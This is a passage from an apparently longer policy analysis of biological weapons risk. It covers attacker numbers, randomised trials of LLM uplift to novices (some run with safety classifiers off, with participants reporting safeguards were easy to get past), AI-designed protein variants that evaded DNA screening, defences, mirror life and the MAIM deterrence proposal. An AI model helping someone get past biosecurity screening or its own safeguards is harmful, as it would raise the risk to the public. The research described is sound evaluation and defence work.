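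The number of suspected programmes seems to have fallen, even though biotechnology has become much cheaper. In 2002 an American government report listed thirteen countries suspected of having programmes. In April 2025 the United States said that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to do research towards one, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. Cross and Carus conclude that better technology does not by itself make governments want the weapons. They think this is mostly because the weapons are not very useful, and less because of moral disapproval.

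These counts could be badly wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence failed to identify Iraq's main production plant. Before the 2003 invasion, it believed Iraq had a larger programme than in 1991, but investigators later found no such programme. Western governments also greatly underestimated the Soviet programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. A small programme could easily exist today without anyone else knowing.

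The decline is still evidence about intentions. A hundred capable states add little danger if nearly all of them have a close to zero chance of attempting an attack in any year. The chance is especially likely to be that low for contagious weapons. Cross and Carus say that, after COVID-19, it is hard to see why any state would deliberately start a pandemic it could not control.

They make one exception, for an apocalyptic group that wants mass death, and they report that exhaustive searches for such a group today have found none. This is only modestly reassuring, because governments have missed such a group before. According to Koblentz, Aum Shinrikyo had already attempted a dozen biological attacks by the time of its nerve gas attack in March 1995, and neither Japan nor the United States had identified it as a biological threat.

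### Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Most terrorists would gain nothing from a pandemic. Groups with political aims usually need sympathisers, and they would lose them by killing huge numbers of civilians. Koblentz thinks the most dangerous groups are religious extremists whose beliefs permit mass murder and who don't depend on broad public support. Some may welcome severe retaliation because they see it as part of a final battle between good and evil.

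Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and scientifically trained members, including a virologist, but all of its biological attacks failed because it inadvertently used harmless versions of its agents. This could mean that biological weapons are very hard to make, since a rich group with years to work on them could not do it, or that the world was lucky, since a more competent scientist might have avoided the cult's mistake. The cult was certainly willing to kill, since it did so in its nerve gas attacks.

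When Koblentz wrote, al-Qaeda was also known to want biological weapons but was not believed to have obtained any. The 9/11 Commission later reported that a recruit with a biology degree had spent several months trying to grow anthrax in a laboratory near Kandahar. The American invasion of Afghanistan cut his work short, so we do not know how far he would have got.

Two failures tell us little about how likely a determined group is to succeed. Two serious attempts would both fail 25 per cent of the time if each had an even chance of success, and 81 per cent of the time if each had a 10 per cent chance. The two failures are therefore evidence for the lower figure, but only by a factor of about three.

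Neither group would have caused a catastrophe even if it had succeeded, because the agents that Aum released, and the one that al-Qaeda's recruit tried to grow, do not spread from person to person in practice. The non-state biological attack that made the most people ill was much cruder. In 1984 the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning.

### How many people could make one

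Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the past is a poor guide. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned of a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Many scientists already have the skills to make known viruses. In his view, we are protected because nobody knows which of these viruses would spread around the world. If researchers identified one and published its genetic sequence, all of those scientists would immediately be able to start a pandemic. He therefore wants scientists to stop looking for such viruses.

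On this view, one well-intentioned paper could raise the number of possible attackers from almost zero to thousands. Nobody would have to build a factory, so inspectors would have nothing new to find.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a specialist on weapons proliferation, is much more sceptical that knowledge spreads this easily. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) examines past programmes, including those of the Soviet Union, the United States, Iraq and Aum. She found that money, equipment and written instructions were often not enough. Scientists also needed tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and working with experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. One Soviet plant took several years to reproduce a weapon that another had already made, despite having the instructions and help from experienced staff.

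She also found that organisation matters. Secrecy makes it harder for people to learn from each other, and frightened scientists may hide mistakes from their bosses. These problems would be extreme in a small group in hiding. People in a well-run university laboratory would avoid them, but would find it harder to hide work on a weapon.

Esvelt and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley are partly discussing different weapons. Most of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes from programmes that were meant to produce a reliable weapon in quantity, which is a large industrial task. An attacker using a contagious virus might be able to skip much of that work, because the virus would multiply by itself. Her cases are therefore less reassuring about pandemics than about anthrax.

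But an attacker would still need to know that the virus would spread well, and laboratory evidence often fails to predict what happens in a human population. Cross and Carus quote a University of Cambridge researcher who calls the move from design to physical testing "a significant pinch point". Esvelt's warning is a convincing account of how access could widen suddenly, but it depends on somebody first identifying such a virus with reasonable confidence.

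### Which attackers add the most risk

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked in 2020 whether we should worry more about the many people with few resources or the few powerful actors. In their model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, and failing at any one stops the attack. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step, but there are far fewer of them.

The model uses smooth curves for both power and success, but a simpler example gives the same pattern. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 20 per cent chance of success at each step, and ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance. The table shows how many would succeed on average if they all tried.

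| Steps needed | Successful weak actors | Successful strong actors | Weak actors' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 400 | 8.1 | 98% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 71% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 11% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 4.3 | 0.6% |

When an attack takes many steps, almost all the danger comes from powerful actors, such as states and well-funded organisations. As the number of steps falls to only a few, weak actors quickly become the main danger because there are so many of them. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that an attack today would most likely come from a powerful actor, but that this could change if technology let people skip steps. They also find that when the steps are not equally hard, the hardest one matters most. Making a step easier changes little if people almost always succeed at it already.

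The example assumes everybody is equally willing to attack, but a state has more to lose than a small cult and is easier to deter. If strong actors were a hundred times less willing than weak ones, weak actors would be the main danger even at six steps. The model also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others, but somebody who is good at one kind of laboratory work is probably good at other kinds too. This would make weak actors more dangerous than the table suggests, because a few of them would be unusually good at every step.

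### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might make these steps easier by explaining procedures and answering questions when something goes wrong. They do very well in written biology tests, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner can do the physical work with a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were given 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of the process for making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google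 DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models did seem to help a little with the intermediate steps. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored, participants with the models were more likely to reach the stage than those without. The models appeared to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of participants succeeded with them and 55 per cent without. In an unplanned analysis of the pooled results, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made success somewhat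 less likely or more than twice as likely.

The trial was too small to give a clearer answer because far fewer people completed the core tasks than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without language models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

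The trial gives little support for the idea that a benefit of 1.4 times per task would multiply across a whole project. The researchers' model put the benefit for the three core tasks together at about 1.3 times, not the 2.7 times that multiplying 1.4 across three tasks would give. If the benefit did multiply in full, then in the example with weak and strong actors, raising the weak actors' chance from 20 to 28 per cent at each of six steps would raise their average number of successes from 0.6 to 4.8.

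Tacit knowledge is one possible explanation for the low success rates. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a physical skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also gave many wrong answers, which beginners often could not recognise. But more than half of the participants without models taught themselves to grow cells, which experts had thought would be difficult to learn without a teacher. Tacit knowledge may therefore be less of an obstacle for some tasks than specialists expect.

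Even the participants who succeeded did not show that they could make a weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not require anyone to combine the separate tasks into a complete project.

### Planning studies and newer models

Novices benefit much more from language models when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based problems. Those with language models were about 4.2 times as accurate, with a plausible range from 2.6 to 6.9. They also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, though the experts had much less time for each question. The models often did even better alone, which suggests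 that the novices were not using them well.

Nearly 90 per cent of these participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. But there were only 57 participants, and most did just one task each.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes from the two studies that language models probably help far more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. The two studies provide little evidence about such people, though Esvelt worries more about them than about complete beginners.

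Newer models might be more dangerous than those of mid-2025, but most of the newer evidence comes from developers and concerns planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. People with a little scientific education wrote plans for attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties, and experts scored the plans without knowing which writers had used an Amazon model. The model sometimes gave instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

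Anthropic distinguishes between known weapons and novel ones. In its June 2026 system card (a report on abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate the danger. If it is right, the immediate concern is that AI will make capable groups more capable. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, most of the risk also comes from such groups.

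Nobody seems to have published a randomised laboratory trial with models from 2026. The trial by Hong and colleagues is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn many beginners into competent virologists, but it provides little evidence about what today's models can do for a trained biologist.

### Whether any existing biological weapon is decisive in anyone's hands

A weapon that does not spread from person to person is almost certainly not decisive in this sense. The worst estimate for a single anthrax attack was 3 million casualties. Even if all of them died, it would take 400 such attacks to kill 1.2 billion people, and no non-state group has carried out an attack on that scale.

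Contagious diseases are the real concern, but the threshold for a catastrophe is very high for them too. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, so a catastrophe would need to be about eighty times as deadly. World GDP fell by around 3 per cent in 2020 and soon recovered. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed about 5 per cent of the world's people, by the higher estimates. An attacker would therefore need a disease much deadlier than any pandemic of the last hundred years or so, and it would have to keep spreading while governments and frightened people tried to stop it. Earlier pandemics were deadlier, so this is not impossible.

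An untrained person very probably could not do this today, with or without AI. A small group of trained biologists probably could not either, but we should be less confident of that, because hardly any such groups have tried and the trials have not tested people like them. We know least about states. A government with a secret programme and good scientists might already have a pathogen that could cause a catastrophe, but it would have little reason to release one that could kill its own people.

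## Reducing the danger by defence and by limits on access

A contagious virus is dangerous only if an attacker can get hold of it and people can catch it. Governments could work to prevent either without watching everybody all the time. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt proposes keeping the knowledge and DNA needed to make a pandemic virus away from nearly everyone, detecting new diseases while few people have them, and stopping people from catching them. He thinks limits on access mainly allow time to build the defences.

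### Vaccines may come too late

Vaccines can be an extremely good defence. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. But a vaccine usually works against only one disease or a few related ones, so people may have to develop a new one after an attack.

Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of reading a virus's genome. Testing, manufacturing and distributing it take much longer, and the G7 countries have set a target to have one ready within 100 days. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about a quarter of Americans, and perhaps half of Europeans, within 100 days of its first sequencing in November 2021. He expects a virus released in several airports at once to spread faster. An attacker might also choose a virus that existing vaccines and drugs do not stop.

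The United States has cut some of its work on vaccines that can be developed quickly. In August 2025 its health department cancelled 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, that used mRNA, the technology behind the quickest COVID-19 vaccines.

### Respirators for essential workers

Other defences work against diseases that nobody has seen before. Esvelt wants governments to stockpile respirators good enough for essential workers to keep doing their jobs during a very deadly pandemic. He estimates that about 10 per cent of Americans work in health care, critical manufacturing, policing, or the supply of food, water and energy.

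The best existing type of respirator uses a battery-powered pump to blow filtered air into a mask. By Esvelt's rough estimate, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units of virus, and a respirator in perfect condition would let through one to six. He suggests adding germicidal lights to deal with those. The equipment would also have to be comfortable for a whole shift and safe to take off. When he wrote, nobody had developed an affordable respirator that met all his requirements, though he thought developing one would probably require no fundamental advance.

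Protecting everyone else with masks is much harder. Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a randomised trial in about 600 Bangladeshi villages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Free masks and repeated encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 per cent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 per cent. The benefit was modest, but more than half of the people in the villages given masks still did not wear them properly.

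### Cleaning the air

Cleaning indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) compares methods by "equivalent air changes per hour". A device provides ten equivalent air changes per hour if it removes or kills airborne viruses as quickly as ventilation supplying ten roomfuls of clean air every hour.

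Several methods use ultraviolet-C light, which kills microbes by damaging their molecules. Conventional lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers aim them across the room above people's heads. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that hardly gets through the outermost layer of skin or the film of tears over the eye, so they can shine directly on people.

| Method | Air changes per hour in tests | Cost | Main drawbacks |
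| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open windows and doors | 28 (median in eight hospitals) | Low, apart from heating and cooling | Weather, noise, outdoor pollution |
| Portable filter | About 10 in a small room | About $80–90 a year to run a home-made one, which costs under $100 to build | Noise, people turning it down |
| Upper-room ultraviolet light | 24 (against tuberculosis in hospital rooms) | $900–1,600 per fixture | Needs a high ceiling and air that mixes well |
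| Far-UVC light | 35–184, depending on the permitted dose (against bacteria in a test chamber) | $10,000–20,000 a year per 1,000 square feet | Price, ozone, few long-term safety studies |
| Triethylene glycol vapour | 12–28 (in unventilated chambers) | Under $300 for a dispenser, plus about $130 a year for a small room | Few studies of long-term exposure in people |

If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate and the air in the room mixes well, the concentration of virus is roughly inversely proportional to the number of air changes an hour. In a room that already gets three, a portable filter that adds ten would therefore cut the concentration by 77 per cent, upper-room lights that add 24 would cut it by 89 per cent, and far-UVC lights that add 184 would cut it by 98 per cent. These figures leave out virus that passes directly between people standing close together.

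The case for far-UVC is promising but incomplete. Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues tested four ceiling lamps in a room where people were cleaning mouse cages (*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus*, 2024). Lerner and colleagues put the effect on an airborne mouse virus at 2,960 equivalent air changes an hour, assuming the air mixed poorly. But they found only one long-term safety study in people, which followed six ophthalmologists for a year at low doses. Mice prone to skin cancer showed no obvious harm after 66 weeks, although a few studies have found slight damage to skin or cells in a dish. The lamps also produce ozone, so rooms that use them need good ventilation or filters.

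For now, Lerner and colleagues recommend upper-room lights for high-ceilinged places where people spend a lot of time, and far-UVC for places they visit briefly.

Price may be as big an obstacle as safety. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the United States about $300 billion in 2017, or roughly $2,000 per worker. Far-UVC lamps for 1,000 square feet cost as much per year as infections among five to ten workers. If the lamps prevented half of all infections, an employer would need ten to twenty people in that space to break even, which is crowded for an office. Upper-room lights are much easier to justify, at about $300 per unit per year when bought in bulk.

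### Trials in care homes

Randomised trials have not yet shown that cleaner air prevents many infections. Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues (2025), in *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, switched ultraviolet devices on and off in four Australian care homes over about two years. Staff recorded 248 infections with the devices off and 227 with them on. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the devices on, but the plausible range ran from 23 per cent lower to 9 per cent higher. An analysis the researchers added later found a statistically significant reduction of 12 per cent.

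The devices were only in shared areas such as corridors and dining rooms, so they could not prevent infections in bedrooms. The researchers had also designed the trial to detect a 50 per cent reduction, so it could easily miss a small benefit.

But a larger trial of portable filters in 91 English care homes found no evidence that they reduced infections, according to *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*. However, *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units* reports that the organisers asked staff to keep the filters on low settings, which they expected residents to find more acceptable. In shared rooms, each filter cleaned 160 cubic metres of air an hour, about a third of a typical unit's capacity.

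There is even less evidence about far-UVC in daily use. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, studied 12 Danish care homes without assigning them at random. They planned for ten homes without lamps, one with lamps in common rooms, and one with lamps in bedrooms too. With one home in each lamp group, the effect of the lamps is nearly impossible to separate from other differences between the homes. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with a company that makes the lamps. A review by PreMiEr (2026), a research centre led by Duke University, found that most studies of far-UVC in hospitals were short and done under controlled conditions.

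The two randomised trials are good evidence that ultraviolet devices in shared areas, or filters on low settings, do not prevent most infections in a care home. They are weaker evidence about the effect of powerful devices in nearly every room people use, an approach nobody has tried across a whole city. Lerner and colleagues cite an analysis of historical data in which upper-room ultraviolet lights in schools reduced absences from respiratory illness by a third to a half, except in summer.

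### How much protection stops an epidemic

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. If R is 2.5, a measure that prevents 60 per cent of transmission lowers it to 1, which is enough to stop the outbreak from growing. If R is 5, the same measure lowers it only to 2, and the number of new infections still doubles with each round of infection.

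| R without protection | R after a 60% cut | Cut needed to reach 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 80% |
| 15 (similar to measles) | 6 | 93% |

Combining measures helps a lot. Two independent measures that each prevent 60 per cent of transmission prevent 84 per cent together, which lowers an R of 5 to 0.8. But gaps in coverage matter just as much. If lights prevent 90 per cent of infections in public buildings, but 40 per cent of infections happen at home, the lights prevent only 54 per cent of all infections and lower an R of 2.5 to 1.15.

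*Are far-UVC interventions overhyped*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that germicidal light could reduce airborne spread by 30 to 75 per cent. This would lower an R of 2.5 to between 1.75 and 0.6, which might or might not stop the outbreak. If R were 5, the light would not be enough by itself.

Slowing an epidemic is still useful because it gives people more time to make a vaccine. If 100 people are infected at first and R is 5, the tenth round of infection would include almost a billion people. If R is 2, it would include about 100,000.

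### Noticing an outbreak early

Most tests look for a particular disease, so they can miss a new one. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in sewage from airports and aircraft, and searching for any sequence that is becoming exponentially more common. This could reveal a disease like HIV, which spreads widely before anyone falls seriously ill.

He estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 official ports of entry to the United States would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic worldwide network could cost as little as tens of millions. SecureBio, a non-profit he co-founded, has been developing this approach in a project formerly called the Nucleic Acid Observatory and now called SecureBio Detection. Such a network would cost very little compared with national defence, but no worldwide one exists.

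Suppose the number of people who have caught a disease doubles every three days. A system that detects it after one person in 1,000 has been infected gives ten days' more warning than one that detects it after one person in 100. Those days help much more if the government has respirators ready to hand out than if it still has to order them.

### Building the defences first

All these proposals are examples of differential technological development, Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper, which covers defences, technologies that make another technology safer, and technologies that replace a dangerous one.

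Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He wants people to build air filters, far-UVC lights, better vaccines and more secure software as fast as possible. Bostrom treats differential development as a way to reduce the danger or gain time, but Buterin also sees it as an alternative to central control. He argues that people who can easily defend themselves don't need a powerful authority to protect them, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay independent and decentralised.

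Esvelt put defence first in his own work. In 2013 he realised that gene editing could build a "gene drive", which spreads a genetic change through a wild species. He did not publish the idea until he was confident that it favoured defence. A gene drive takes many generations to spread, sequencing can reveal it, and a second gene drive can overwrite the first.

A pandemic virus has none of these reassuring features, which leads to the main objections to relying on defence.

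One limit of defence is that it has to be in place before an attack. Lerner and colleagues point out that air-cleaning equipment has to run almost every day, almost everywhere that people share indoor air, if it is to stop a disease before anyone has noticed it. Even if governments agreed to pay for this tomorrow, refitting the world's buildings would take many years, and an attacker could act before they finished.

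Protection also has to reach nearly everyone. If the richest countries protected a billion people perfectly, more than seven billion others would still be vulnerable. A sufficiently deadly disease could kill 1.2 billion people without infecting anybody in the protected countries.

Defences may also fail against unexpected threats. Air cleaning does little against a disease that spreads by sex, insects or contaminated food, and nothing against one that destroys crops. An attacker who knows which defences exist can look for a way around them. General measures reveal less to an attacker than vaccines do, because installing an air filter does not show which virus a government fears most.

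But general measures may not be strong enough for the worst diseases. Lerner and colleagues cite a model of measles in schools that combined better building filters, much more ventilation and powerful portable air cleaners. Even with all three, unvaccinated pupils faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in ordinary classrooms.

Given these objections, defence alone is unlikely to be enough if a very contagious and deadly virus becomes easy to make in the next few years. The objections are weaker over several decades, because cheap, safe lights would protect against colds and flu as well as attacks, and employers and schools might install them without thinking about terrorism. The premise that defence can never contain the damage is therefore unproven, but nobody has yet built a defence that shows it is false.

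### How companies screen DNA orders

Limits on access could reduce the danger until defences improve. Biologists often order DNA from specialist companies, which build it from a sequence that the customer sends them. This makes synthetic DNA a choke point. A company that screens its orders does roughly the following:

1. It checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the DNA.
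2. Software compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
3. If there is a match, an expert looks at the order, because many matches are harmless.
4. The company asks the customer for more information, such as proof that their institution has approved the work.
5. It then fills or refuses the order, keeps a record, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

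The companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen orders. Esvelt put their share of the world market at about 80 per cent in 2022. Membership is voluntary, however, and nobody regularly checks that members keep to the standard. An attacker can also go to a company that does not screen, so covering 80 per cent of the market does not stop 80 per cent of attackers. False alarms make the problem worse, because companies that pay experts to review them have higher costs than competitors that do not.

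Benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make DNA in-house, could remove the choke point. A manufacturer could build screening software into each machine, but if the machine also stored the list of dangerous sequences, someone could extract the list and look for ways around it. Esvelt therefore wants every machine to work only when it can connect to an up-to-date outside screening service.

### Screening an order without reading it

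Companies do not want to reveal to an outside screening service what they are developing, and the service should not reveal its list of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA, a free screening system that Esvelt helped to found, uses cryptography to keep both secret.

A simple example shows the basic idea. Suppose the company represents a piece of its order by the number 2.

- The company picks a secret number, 3, and sends the service 2³, which is 8.
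- The service has its own secret number, 5, and sends back 8⁵, which is 32,768.
- The company undoes its own step by taking the cube root, which leaves 32. This is 2⁵, the original number disguised with the service's secret.

The service has disguised every piece on its list of dangerous sequences in the same way, so the order matches if 32 is on the disguised list. The check reveals neither the 2 to the service nor the original list to the company. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, but the real system uses arithmetic that is practically impossible to reverse. It also divides the service's secret between several computers so that no single one holds it.

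The system can also screen for dangers that are not yet public. A scientist who finds a dangerous sequence can report it privately to the list's managers, who can add it along with many harmless decoys. Companies can then block the sequence without the public learning that it is dangerous.

Cryptographic screening is a narrow version of the privacy-preserving surveillance that Nielsen wants, since it checks every order without anyone having to read the harmless ones. Doing the same for everything people say and do would be much harder, because nobody can list everything suspicious. Cryptography also would not solve the problem of inspecting laboratories under the Biological Weapons Convention, where legality can depend on the owner's intentions.

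### Whether screening works

Two tests suggest that existing screening is weak but that companies can improve it.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt reported in 2024 that they had tried, with the FBI's knowledge, to buy disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and that 36 sent them. Selling the fragments was legal, so the result does not show that the companies broke any rules. But screening that failed at 36 of 38 companies would not stop a competent attacker.

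In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, a team led by Microsoft, tested whether AI could help people avoid screening. They used AI tools to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, and found that screening programs missed many of them. After the developers updated their software, the programs caught an average of about 97 per cent of the versions that seemed most likely to work. The team worked only on computers, so we do not know how many of the altered proteins would have been harmful.

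A 3 per cent failure rate would be quite good if each attacker tried only once. But an attacker who could try 100 times, with independent results, would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Companies therefore need to report suspicious orders and share what they find, so that a customer cannot simply try again elsewhere.

Esvelt estimates that secure, universal screening of DNA orders could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold. No such system exists yet, and the estimate assumes that attackers depend on buying DNA. Screening would do little to stop a government or a well-funded group that can make its own.

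### The rules in 2026

American rules on screening are unsettled. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), the government began with voluntary guidance in 2010. In April 2024 the White House published OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Under it, federally funded researchers would have to buy DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In September 2026 the US health department still listed the replacement as pending on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Even the 2024 rules covered only federally funded work, so an attacker paying with their own money could have ignored them.

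A stricter law has considerable support. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), a group including scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require every company selling DNA to American customers to screen its orders. The bill also provides for audits and for tests in which people try to get past the screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*.

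Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. A law in the United States or the European Union would affect foreign companies that wanted to sell there, but would not stop them from selling unscreened DNA elsewhere.

### Mirror life

Scientists can also limit access to a dangerous technology by deciding not to create it. Mirror life is the clearest recent example.

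Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things on Earth make their proteins from left-handed building blocks and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down more slowly.

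In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be catastrophic. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect mirror bacteria in people, animals or plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Some of the scientists, including Adamala, had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group thought that success was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to make mirror bacteria without strong evidence that it would be safe. They did not want to ban mirror-image molecules.

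The main uncertainty is whether mirror bacteria could find enough food, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and that certain bacteria can live on these.

In 2025 scientists met in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to discuss what to do about mirror organisms, and a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating them. Researchers still disagree about how early research should stop. Some would forbid making a mirror-image ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins, because it would be a big step towards a mirror cell. Others want one because it could make new medicines.

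This restraint is encouraging, but it was unusually easy. Few laboratories could do the work, success was many years away, and scientists could keep most of the benefits by making the molecules without making an organism. Restraint also requires everyone with the necessary skills to agree, which becomes less likely as more people acquire those skills.

Agreement is harder when researchers expect the dangerous work itself to save lives. Some scientists look for animal viruses that could cause a pandemic so that others can prepare vaccines. Esvelt estimates that identifying such viruses would, on average, kill about a hundred times as many people as it saved, because few of them would ever infect humans naturally and somebody might misuse the results. His estimate depends heavily on how likely misuse is, which nobody knows. The US Agency for International Development ended its $125 million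 virus-hunting programme early, in 2023.

### Whether these measures amount to central control

Respirators, clean air and early warning do not require central control over the whole world. A city can install germicidal lights whether or not its neighbours do, and governments might make the lights compulsory in new buildings, as they do with fire safety measures.

Universal DNA screening would be central control if one body decided which sequences were dangerous and every government enforced its decisions, but it would cover only one product. The authority could refuse to let somebody have part of a virus, but it could not listen to their conversations or tell their government what to do. This is much closer to the control of fissile material than to Bostrom's Panopticon. Governments could also run separate systems with a shared list, so that no single authority had the final say, but then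 one country with lax rules could supply attackers everywhere.

Partial measures could greatly reduce the danger if combined. In the earlier example, a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one in a million chance of trying in any year, which gave an annual hazard of 63 per cent. Suppose screening cut the number of capable people a hundredfold, as Esvelt hopes, and better defences made each attack ten times less likely to succeed. The annual hazard would fall to 0.1 per cent, and the risk over fifty years would be about 5 per cent. This reduction wouldn't require anyone to wear a camera, although 5 per cent is still a high risk for a catastrophe of this size.

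The premise that narrower limits on access will fail is therefore too strong for the near future. It is more plausible in the long run, because screening depends on most people having to buy DNA or use a machine that somebody else controls. If people could easily build an unrestricted machine, governments would have to control its components, the chemicals it used, or the people who knew how to build it. Each of these controls would affect more innocent people. How much central control is necessary may depend on whether good defences are ready while access to DNA can still be controlled.

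## Artificial intelligence as a decisive capability

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied the logic of nuclear deterrence to artificial intelligence in their paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define "superintelligence" as AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain.

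The paper uses two of the three meanings of "decisive". A state with the only superintelligence might gain weapons and wealth that no rival could match, which would make superintelligence decisive over rivals. Terrorists might use a capable model to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and in that case the model is closer to being decisive in anyone's hands. A state could also lose control of its own system and endanger everyone, including itself.

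The paper therefore proposes two main remedies. States would deter each other from trying to build a superintelligence. They would also keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists by tracking advanced computer chips, much as governments track fissile material, and by guarding the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

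### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage its AI project. They might secretly spoil a training run, attack the project's computers, or fire missiles at its data centres. A state that expected sabotage would have little reason to attempt dominance.

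Unlike mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies mainly on denial rather than punishment, because the rival wrecks the project before it is finished. The closest precedents are Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq and Syria and the preventive strikes that some American generals wanted in the 1940s.

Nuclear deterrence is more stable when missile submarines are hard to find. Under MAIM, however, states fear hidden projects, so each has to leave its most valuable project where its enemies can see and damage it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would not kill many civilians.

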